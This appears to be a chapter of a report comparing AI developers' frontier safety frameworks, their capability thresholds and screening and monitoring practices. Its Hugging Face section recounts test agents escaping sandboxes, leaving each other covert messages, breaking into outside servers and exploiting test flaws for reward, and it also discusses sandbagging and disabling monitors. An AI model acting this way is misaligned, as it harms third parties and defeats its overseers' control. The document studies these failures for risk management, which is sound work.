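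Suppose a path to a major cyberattack has four steps: finding an unknown flaw, writing a program to exploit it, getting into the network, and shutting down the equipment. If criminal groups can already do the last two, a model that can do the first two would make the attack possible. Evaluators can then concentrate on those two steps and rule out this path if the model clearly fails at either one. This takes less work than testing everything a hacker might do, but it depends on correctly identifying which steps attackers need help with. A group that could already write exploits would only need help finding the flaw, so a model that could find flaws would be dangerous in its hands even if it had failed the exploit-writing test.

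Google has set critical levels for four domains:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, where the level is exploratory;
- machine learning research, where one level is for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and a higher one is for a model that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities.

Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which apply to less capable models and less severe harms. One level covers models that create a material risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack that would cause significant but not severe harm. Tracked Capability Levels have little in common with OpenAI's Tracked Categories, despite the similar name.

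The other concerns a model's own behaviour. A model reaches it when it is so aware of its situation, and so able to get round basic oversight, that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then assesses the risk periodically, considering how the model tends to behave and how the company uses it internally.

The lower levels help distinguish between harms that a single high threshold would group together, as a risk matrix groups the risks within one band. At a tracked level, Google must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and at a critical level it must also write a safety case. Google does not yet have a tracked level for cyberattacks or manipulation, so a model that made moderately damaging cyberattacks much easier would not reach any level.

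### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the second if it can replace the few specialists whose expertise a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this type with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

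The threshold for misaligned AI depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It covers systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside major AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors. The same model could therefore reach the threshold as a coding agent with access to training code, but not when sold to customers without that access.

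The last threshold is for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-level research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research, because that field probably suits the strengths of current models and is easier to assess than the others, and because faster AI progress could make all the other threats arrive sooner.

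Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold would also be met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Double speed means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

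Anthropic's policy does not give general criteria like OpenAI's, but the company promises to explain in its regular risk reports how it decides which threats to assess. The policy sets no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic restricts what its Fable models will do in cybersecurity. Anthropic does not intend the policy to be comprehensive, and deals with legal definitions of catastrophic risk in other documents.

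### Where the lists disagree

| Risk area | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, legal document | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tiers | Critical and tracked levels | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Threat models still in development | Included with biological and chemical | No threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tiers | Critical level | No threshold |
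| Manipulation | Not included | Exploratory, mainly monitoring | Exploratory critical level | No threshold |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Two critical levels | Threshold |
| A model acting against its developer | Research Categories | Exploratory tiers | Tracked level | Threshold, depending on use |

The three companies build similar models, so their disagreement mostly reflects different choices about which harms belong in a framework and how much evidence a threshold needs. An auditor who treated one company's list as complete would miss areas that a competitor considers dangerous. A smaller developer without its own threat-modelling team could sensibly start by combining the three lists, which takes an afternoon.

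The companies agree more on what to compare a model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google generally uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023 for new biological and chemical weapons. A fixed baseline matters because models improve in small steps. If evaluators compared each model with the one before, every release might add only a little risk, and models could become very dangerous without any release crossing a threshold.

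### Does "measurable" mean "easy to test"?

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. Measurability has some justification as a criterion, because a threshold that nobody can measure is unlikely to stop a release. The company can always argue that its model has not reached it. The allocation rule also gives little time to risks that are hard to test. But the company then has to reduce those risks in some other way, and the five criteria do not ensure that it will.

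Developers usually reply that they research or monitor the other areas instead of testing them. This is fairly convincing for nuclear weapons. OpenAI says that it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting, and that anyone building one would still need fissile material and secret expertise. Those obstacles remain whatever the model can do, and governments are better placed to test for the risk.

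For manipulation, the reply is weaker but still reasonable. Monitoring can reveal hundreds of accounts producing similar political messages, but it is less likely to show whether the messages changed anyone's mind. It also starts only once people are using the model, a delay that a company can perhaps accept for a harm that builds up slowly. Google's exploratory level shows that a developer can write a threshold for manipulation, but evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model had "substantially" changed beliefs and behaviour, as the level requires.

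The reply is least convincing for models that act against their developer's wishes, because a model can do serious damage before anyone reads an alert. OpenAI tracked cybersecurity as a capability, but it placed the tendency to exceed a task or bypass controls in its Research Categories. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools. For models above a certain capability level, it has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools.

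A developer that relies on monitoring for a risk it cannot test for should therefore examine the monitor more closely than usual. The coding-agent company's monitor came last in the FMEA ranking, but it should be near the top if the company has no good test for whether the agent would sabotage training code, because the monitor is then one of the few defences left.

Sandbagging is a different problem because it can undermine the tests in the Tracked Categories. If a model can hide its abilities, a low score in biology does not show that it is safe. OpenAI's cautious upper limit is a sensible response. For example, if a model scores 40% on a test with a 60% threshold, but experiments suggest that it could be hiding as much as 25 percentage points, the company should assume a score of 65% and treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Estimating those 25 points is hard because it requires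 research into an area that OpenAI has not yet learned to measure well.

Even in areas they can measure, developers rely partly on judgement. In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it tightened its controls on the model before it had firmer evidence. According to OpenAI, some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a good score on them does not prove that it has.

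OpenAI could use the same cautious rule for its Research Categories, by assuming that a model has a dangerous ability until there is evidence that it does not. OpenAI would then sometimes add safeguards against a danger that did not exist. That might be acceptable for safeguards that help against several risks at once, such as removing credentials that an agent doesn't need.

Developers can also use evidence other than tests. For machine learning research, Google may look at how much its own models are speeding up its work, because it doubts that outsiders would put much more effort into such research than it does. The coding-agent company could count how often its agent has tried to use credentials outside its task. Such a record gives better evidence about ordinary use than about rare sabotage, but when no test exists, it is better than no evidence.

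On balance, difficulty of measurement is a poor reason to leave a risk off the main list, though it is a good reason to choose a different method of checking. OpenAI's Research Categories reduce the problem, and some of them lead to extra safeguards once a model is High in a Tracked Category. But the framework sets no deadline for promoting them to Tracked Categories, and the November 2026 system card had the same three Tracked Categories as the April 2025 framework. OpenAI judged its models unable to pose severe cyber risks at the start of those 19 months, and they had reached the Critical threshold by the end.

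A list of named risks leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) included a process for finding unknown categories of risk. Under version 2, OpenAI tracks an area only if it has a plausible causal path to harm. The company reviews its categories periodically, but it can only review dangers it has noticed. Mowshowitz preferred the first version's approach, arguing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the point of a category for unknown risks is to cover threats nobody has identified yet.

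### Low marks for finding new risks

Outside reviewers have criticised the same gap across the industry. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. The companies scored between 8% and 35%.

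Almost none of the companies had a systematic way to look for unknown risks. Most also failed to give a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or to say what level of capability would make them pause development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so a few careless companies don't fully explain the low marks.

The scores measure what companies say in writing, and a company may do more or less than it says. An overall percentage also depends on how the scorers divide a subject into criteria and weight them, so a gap of a few points between two companies means little.

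One could also object that other industries set the wrong standard. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) also draws on aviation and nuclear power, and recommends doing much of the risk management before the final training run. OpenAI sees such industries as a model to aim for, but warns that equally rigorous safety arguments are hard to make for AI because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. This is a fair reason to doubt that developers can give precise probabilities, but a weaker reason not to search for unknown risks, since unexpected behaviour makes that search more important.

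Some of the scores are also out of date. Google has since added its tracked levels, and Anthropic has rewritten its policy and promised to publish its criteria for choosing threats. Both companies might now score higher on identifying risks. As of November 2026, OpenAI had not changed its Preparedness Framework since Stelling and colleagues scored it, so their criticism of how companies look for unknown risks still applies to it.

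## Which models and updates get the full set of tests?

Once a developer has set capability thresholds, it has to compare each new model with them, and it changes its models often. A deep assessment can involve laboratory studies or long sessions with outside experts, which is too much to repeat for every update. Developers therefore use staged screening, in which they use a quick test to choose which updates get a deep assessment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the features that developers' policies share, but the leading companies have quite different rules for what triggers a deep assessment.

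### What a cheap first test saves

Suppose a developer makes 40 updates a year, and 4 of them take a model across a threshold. The screening test flags 90% of the updates that cross and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. On average, it flags 3.6 of the 4 crossings and 7.2 of the other 36 updates. Experts then carry out about 11 deep assessments a year, and the developer misses 0.4 crossings a year, or one every two and a half years.

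Suppose also that a deep assessment takes four expert-weeks and always gives the right answer, while a screening test takes half a day. The table compares this screen with a weaker one, a stricter one and no screen.

| Screen | Crossings flagged | False alarms | Deep assessments | Crossings missed | Expert-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (assess everything) | n/a | n/a | 40 | 0 | 160 |
| Ordinary | 90% | 20% | 10.8 | 0.4 | 47 |
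| Weak | 60% | 20% | 9.6 | 1.6 | 42 |
| Strict | 97.5% | 40% | 18.3 | 0.1 | 77 |

The ordinary screen saves 113 expert-weeks. The weak screen misses four times as many crossings but leaves experts with almost the same workload, so a manager who looks only at workload would not notice the difference. Before any test, an update has a 10% chance of having crossed a threshold. Passing the ordinary screen lowers that chance to 1.4%, while passing the weak one lowers it only to 5.3%.

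Replacing the weak screen with the ordinary one takes about 4 more expert-weeks for each missed crossing it prevents, which is well worth it. Replacing the ordinary screen with the strict one takes about 100 more expert-weeks for each. That may still be worthwhile for a biological weapons threshold, but probably not for a threshold where the developer would soon notice a mistake and could reverse it.

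Missing a dangerous model in the screen is serious because the later checks depend on the screen's result. Under Google's framework, for example, a model that reaches none of the capability levels counts as an acceptable risk, so nobody has to assess whether its safeguards are adequate for a dangerous model.

### Google's sequence

Google carries out a full critical capability assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. For later versions, it works in stages:

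1. After a round of post-training (the later training that shapes how a model behaves), Google does a material capability change assessment. It looks at where the model came from, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks.
2. Google may then run light versions of its early-warning tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model is still below the capability levels.
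3. If the model has improved materially, and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk, it does another full assessment. Evaluators test specific threats and give the model the tools and computing power that a real user would probably add.
4. If the model reaches an alert threshold, experts work out how close it is to the critical level and Google draws up a response plan.

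Google sets an alert threshold far enough below the critical level to give a warning if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is the safety buffer. Google may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress speeds up. It may also update the threshold when a model has reached it but is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable.

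In the first stage, Google compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, which may be several versions back. Like the fixed baselines in the safety frameworks, this stops small improvements from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a developer does a full assessment whenever a score rises by at least 10%, and each update raises it by 8%. If the developer compared each update with the one before, it would never do another full assessment, even though the score would be 47% higher after five updates. If it compared each update with the last fully assessed version, it would do a full assessment at the second update, when the score would be 17% higher.

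The general benchmarks are a weaker part of the sequence. Extra training on security code could make a model much better at hacking without changing its average score on school-level science and mathematics. Google also looks at a model's origin, so staff may notice what the extra training was for, but the light tests for dangerous capabilities are optional. Running these tests on every version would be safer, and they are mostly automated and need few resources.

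### OpenAI's two kinds of test

OpenAI divides its capability tests into Scalable Evaluations and Deep Dives. Scalable Evaluations are automated. For each one, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, which is a score that would suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold. Deep Dives check whether the automated results are right through demanding work such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and outside evaluations.

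Every model the framework covers goes through the Scalable Evaluations before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can either decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a Deep Dive. If all the scores are below their indicative thresholds, the group may clear the model without a Deep Dive.

The indicative thresholds are therefore important, and some are hard to set. For one biology test about how coronaviruses enter cells, OpenAI set the threshold at 0.75 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this approach preliminary. Astra scored 0.42, so a moderate error in the threshold would not have changed the result. If it had scored 0.70, the choice between a threshold of 0.65 and one of 0.75 would have decided whether the test counted as a warning.

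OpenAI's rule for which updates to test is broader than Google's in one respect. Google's rule for later versions depends on changes in capability. OpenAI's rule covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. That includes significant changes in how people can use an old model, such as letting customers train it further or publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the model. If the coding-agent company let its agent merge code without human approval, the model would be no more capable, but the agent could do much more damage.

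OpenAI is less strict by default with models derived from one it has already found to be below the High threshold. These include distilled models, which are usually smaller and are trained to imitate a larger one, and quantized models, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory. Such models ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly.

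The default is sensible for distilled and quantized models, because a copy is usually weaker than the original. But it also covers fine-tuned models, whose extra training on chosen data can add skills the original lacked. The default is also circular, because the developer may have no reason to suspect an unexpected increase in capability until it tests the model. Running only the Scalable Evaluations on derived models would largely solve this with little effort. The default does not apply to models derived from one that has already reached High.

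### Anthropic's calendar and Europe's rule for similar models

Anthropic relies more on a schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. A similar rule, with a 30-day deadline, covers internal models that could pose much greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research.

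The off-cycle rule covers large jumps that can't wait for the next report, while the regular reports cover gradual progress in which no single step looks significant. But both rules are about publishing an analysis, and they leave Anthropic more freedom to decide which tests to repeat than Google's rules leave Google.

Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together in its Risk Reports, and it has to justify each grouping. OpenAI also documents related models together. It added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card as an appendix, and described another model in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Grouping can save a lot of work, but models that are similar in one way may differ in another. For example, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos can share capability tests, but testers need to examine their safeguards separately.

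The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets more specific conditions that must be met before a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, such as one that has already been through the full risk assessment. The new model's scores on light benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm and know of no other differences that would increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the developer does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk.

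This is stricter than OpenAI's default for derived models, because the developer must use test scores to show that the models are similar. It mainly helps with smaller or cheaper versions, since a new flagship model will normally score higher than the last one. The comparison also depends on the quality of the benchmarks. If the old and new models both score 99%, they look equally safe even if the new one could solve far harder problems.

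### Why a screen misses

**Weak elicitation.** A screen underestimates a model if testers are bad at elicitation, which means drawing out what the model can do. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but a criminal who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. OpenAI tries to avoid this by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the most powerful settings and the best available software around it. It still treats any one-time test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same model.

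A short time limit can make a screen miss a capability too. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra needed 29 hours to build its first working attack on a web browser, so a screen that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. A model may also do badly on purpose if it recognises the test.

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. OpenAI has retired two tests for its High cybersecurity threshold because they were saturated. A saturated test can still show that a model is above High, but not how close it is to Critical. It also hides progress, because even a large improvement in the model may only raise its score from 98% to 99%.

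A low score can be just as uninformative. In a biology test that OpenAI has also retired, the models had to pick which designed proteins would bind to a target. Astra scored 0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. When a generally stronger model does worse, the test may be measuring something other than the ability that worries the developer. OpenAI also found that the test software contained a clue to the answers, and that some earlier versions of the model had noticed it.

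**Jumps between tests.** A model's score can jump from well below an alert threshold to well above it between one test and the next. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. A developer with an alert threshold of 50% would have had no early warning. The change from 5 to 5.1 suggests a small update, so version numbers are a poor guide to which models need testing.

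The jumps have continued. On a newer test, in which models try to break through software similar to OpenAI's internal defences, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 1 of 22 targets and Astra on 10.

### How fast a result goes out of date

Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026 that the time horizons of AI models, mostly on software tasks, double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length of task that the best models can complete half the time grows by 21% in one month, 78% in three months, more than threefold in six months and tenfold in a year.

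A developer can use this rate to set a safety buffer. Suppose it thinks a model would become dangerous once it could complete 40-hour tasks. If it tests every three months, it should set the alert at about 22 hours, because a model just below that level could have a successor at 40 hours by the next test. If it tests every six months, it should set the alert at about 13 hours. If the doubling time fell to 2.4 months, a developer that tested every three months would need to lower its alert to about 17 hours. These figures assume smooth progress, so a developer that has seen jumps like those in cybersecurity needs a wider buffer.

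The same calculation shows how much can change between scheduled reviews. Anthropic may publish a Risk Report up to 30 days after the date it covers, and the next may appear six months later. By then the evidence in the first report could be seven months old, and time horizons could have grown almost fourfold. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reassesses its reports for European regulators at least every six months, and revises them after further training or riskier connections to other systems. With progress this fast, reviews triggered by a change probably matter more than scheduled ones.

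Test results go out of date faster in some fields than in others. Astra made large gains in cybersecurity, but its score of 0.42 on the coronavirus test was almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.43. A developer with limited expert time could reasonably repeat its deep cybersecurity tests more often than its deep biology tests, as long as it keeps running the biology tests that need little expert time to catch a sudden rise in scores.

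An old result can also become misleading when the model has not changed, because new tools or better prompts may let people do things with it that its original testers could not. The coding-agent company should therefore retest after a fixed period as well as after certain changes, each of which calls for only some of the tests.

| What has happened | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The company installs a new model or trains the old one further | All the screening tests, followed by a deep assessment where a score has risen sharply |
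| The agent gets a new tool or wider credentials | Every route to harm that uses them |
| Engineers stop reviewing some of the agent's changes | The monitor, which is now the main check on those changes |
| Someone reports an incident or a near miss | The route involved, and others that depend on the same safeguard |
| Nothing has changed for three months | The screening tests, with the best tools now available |

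### Astra, from warning to rating

OpenAI's Astra shows how the stages work under pressure. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating. The company had reached that conclusion only the night before.

OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all use of it as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that many of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure environments. Safety research had priority in the move.

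The Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let some training continue under its new requirements. This is looser than a complete halt but arguably consistent with the framework, since OpenAI had defined those requirements and had not yet confirmed the Critical rating.

Meanwhile, the company was collecting better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the score was too high because Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra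 still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts then gave Astra the harder task of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software. They supervised but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra could use up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. It successfully attacked the browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the usual protections. At their request, Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also took control of an operating system within 12 hours.

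On 1 September, 25 days after the warning, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. It released the model two days later with stronger safeguards and limited access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A model can reach the Critical threshold by developing attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The system card describes OpenAI's own successes against two such targets, a browser and an operating system.

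The two sets of tests may have used different time limits, tools or definitions of "hardened", so their results do not necessarily conflict, but they do show that the rating required judgement. OpenAI was probably right to choose the higher rating, since rating the model too high would lead to unnecessary safeguards, while rating it too low could give attackers a very powerful tool. It was also right to tighten security before the final result. Otherwise a model that turned out to be Critical would have spent most of August under controls meant for a less capable one.

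### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

Under precautionary classification, a developer treats a threshold as crossed until there is good evidence that it has not been. This lets the developer skip the deep assessment, but it may pay for safeguards that the model doesn't need.

The choice depends on the cost of each and on how likely the model is to have crossed. Let S be the cost of the safeguards, D the cost of a deep assessment, and q the chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Adding the safeguards at once costs S. Assessing the model first costs D, plus S if it has crossed, for an average of D + qS. Precaution is therefore cheaper when

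S(1 − q) < D.

The left side is the average amount the developer would waste on unnecessary safeguards. In the example of 40 updates, one in three of the updates that the ordinary screen flags has crossed a threshold. If the safeguards take the equivalent of 10 expert-weeks, adding them to every flagged update would waste an average of 6.7 weeks per update. That is more than the 4 weeks a deep assessment takes, so the developer should assess the update first. If further evidence raised the chance of a crossing to 70%, the expected waste would fall to 3 weeks, and the developer should add the safeguards without a deep assessment.

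The case for precaution gets stronger as safeguards become routine. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next. If reuse cuts the work from 10 weeks to 3, adding safeguards to every flagged update wastes only 2 weeks on average. Precaution also looks better if the deep assessment can miss a crossing, a possibility the formula doesn't include. By December 2025, OpenAI was already planning and testing as though each new model could be High for cybersecurity, which was reasonable after the jump from 27% to 76%.

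Safeguards take up engineers' time and also cause trouble for users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems and some tasks unrelated to security. A developer that considered only its own engineers' time would apply safeguards as a precaution too often.

A developer that assumes a model is High as a precaution still has to find out whether it is Critical, and needs to know what the model can do to choose suitable safeguards. OpenAI kept testing Astra after it began treating the model as possibly Critical, so precaution protected the company while the assessment continued.

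Google allows a similar shortcut for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It can skip the full assessment if it judges that the release would be acceptable even for a model that had reached a critical level.

The coding-agent company can use the same reasoning on a smaller scale. Suppose a new version of the agent might be able to disable the company's monitor without anyone noticing. Experts would need two weeks to find out, but an engineer could remove the agent's access to the monitor in a day. Because the safeguard takes less time than the test, the company should remove the access first, however likely it thinks the danger is.

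## How much scrutiny do training, internal testing and internal use get?

An AI model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. During reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success, developers often let it use tools and run programs. Evaluators then test it, sometimes without its usual safeguards, and staff start using it in their own work. Frontier safety frameworks call for much more scrutiny before a public release than at these earlier stages, yet the most serious known break-in by OpenAI's models happened during an internal test.

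### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI gave no model that rating until September 2026, so this rule did not apply to the models it was testing in July. Its second framework, which it wrote to comply with the law, covers the models it releases but covers models it keeps internal only in some cases.

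Google states its exemptions more openly. If a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, Google must judge whether its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. But this judgment is "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For models that could automate AI research or undermine human control, Google extends the requirement to "high-risk internal deployment", but not to further development. Google must still protect the model's weights from theft at every stage.

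Google's reason is that background checks and access restrictions already adequately address misuse by its own staff. This is a fair argument about people, since a company has far fewer employees than customers and knows who they are, but it does not address a model that breaks out of a test by itself. Google's tracked level for stealthy models covers that danger during internal use, but a training run or capability test may count as further development and so fall outside the requirement.

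Anthropic gives more attention to internal use, since its risk reports cover some internal models. But its 30-day rule for much riskier internal models only sets a deadline for publishing an analysis. This is weaker than a condition the company must meet before its staff can use a model.

Developers also have a practical reason to relax safeguards during research. OpenAI turns off its filters in hacking tests to learn what a model can do without them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that models in development may not have finished their safety training. For both reasons, a research environment has fewer protections than the released product and is more dangerous.

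### The test that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access.

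Some agents got out of their sandboxes through a shared service that supplied the sandboxes with software, and they also used the service to leave one another messages. They then looked for the answers to their tasks, and guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. One investigator was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

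The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests.

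Most of the attack came from an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). A developer that reserves its deepest checks for models about to be released would not have run them on this prototype, the most dangerous model involved.

OpenAI blamed the incident partly on the models cheating, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting goals from one another. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. ExploitGym had warned that some tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could have monitored agents more closely when they worked on the unsolved tasks, or stopped them sooner.

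The other cause was that OpenAI had not applied its product safeguards to all its internal tests. In preliminary experiments after the incident, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software of a released product. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors may give less warning of the next incident, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from this one.

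A developer can test hacking ability without turning off every safeguard. OpenAI had good reason to remove the first safeguard in this table, but it could have kept the monitor.

| Safeguard | In the July tests | Would it distort a test of hacking ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks dangerous requests | Off | Yes, because the model could not attempt the task |
| Instructions to stay within the task | Generic instructions only | Probably not much, since they mainly discourage cheating |
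| Second model that reviews risky actions | Off | Perhaps, if it blocks legitimate steps |
| Monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff | Off | No, unless staff stop the run |

### Would a ranking have put this test high?

OpenAI ranked its work by risk when deciding what to monitor. In mid-August, it said it had put internal use and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs first, because they can combine advanced abilities with tools, sensitive systems and networks. But its technical report eight days later described a focus on staff coding "rather than research workloads". METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found that reinforcement learning runs were unmonitored when METR's review began.

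Whichever description is more accurate, the hacking tests were not near the top. They would come last in a ranking by the number of people who can use a model, but first in a ranking by inherent risk, since capable models were running without filters and trying to break into software, and some had far more time to reason than any OpenAI product allows. The tests looked safe only in a ranking by residual risk, because OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it would contain the models, so the sandbox deserved the deepest check of all.

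A sandbox is also easy to overrate when it holds many agents. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. If 20,000 agents each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed is 86%. In July, an agent that found a way out could also tell the others.

Some of the relevant information was public. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, cites May results in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the ExploitGym tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack. Even so, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had underestimated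 the model, according to Constantin. But the risk also depends on what a model would do with its abilities, and these results did not show that a model would attack a company nobody had asked it to attack.

OpenAI had better evidence of that from its own systems. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, the agents overloaded the shared service and it went down. Engineers closed the gaps the agents had used and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found another way out.

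The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand why the message board mattered, which is the kind of missing feedback that STPA looks for. They also treated the problem as a security issue, although repairing one flaw does little to curb a model's tendency to look for others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first saw the Hugging Face break-in the same way.

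A ranking made in April could reasonably have put these tests low, but by the end of June OpenAI had enough evidence to move them to the top.

### Training as a path to harm

The first escapes happened during training. In May, an agent needed files it could not reach without internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept trying and attempted to attack a shared service. Other agents in training later got online.

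Training can also teach a model to behave this way. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test environment, copied the original and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that as one training run went on, agents probed their surroundings more often and serious cases of unauthorised communication increased.

Checks during training can be more useful than the same checks later. They may stop an agent from doing immediate damage and also keep the developer from rewarding behaviour that the finished model would repeat. A test before release might reveal that behaviour, but by then the developer may have to retrain the model.

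Internal use had more scrutiny than training or testing even before July. OpenAI was already monitoring a large majority of its staff's use of coding agents. It also replayed some internal sessions in which a model had misbehaved, using a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. In one of the missed cases, the model tried, without a good reason, to get into other employees' machines.

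The coding-agent company could do the same with its own logs in a day or two. A replay shows whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour the company already knows about, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the monitor can catch new kinds.

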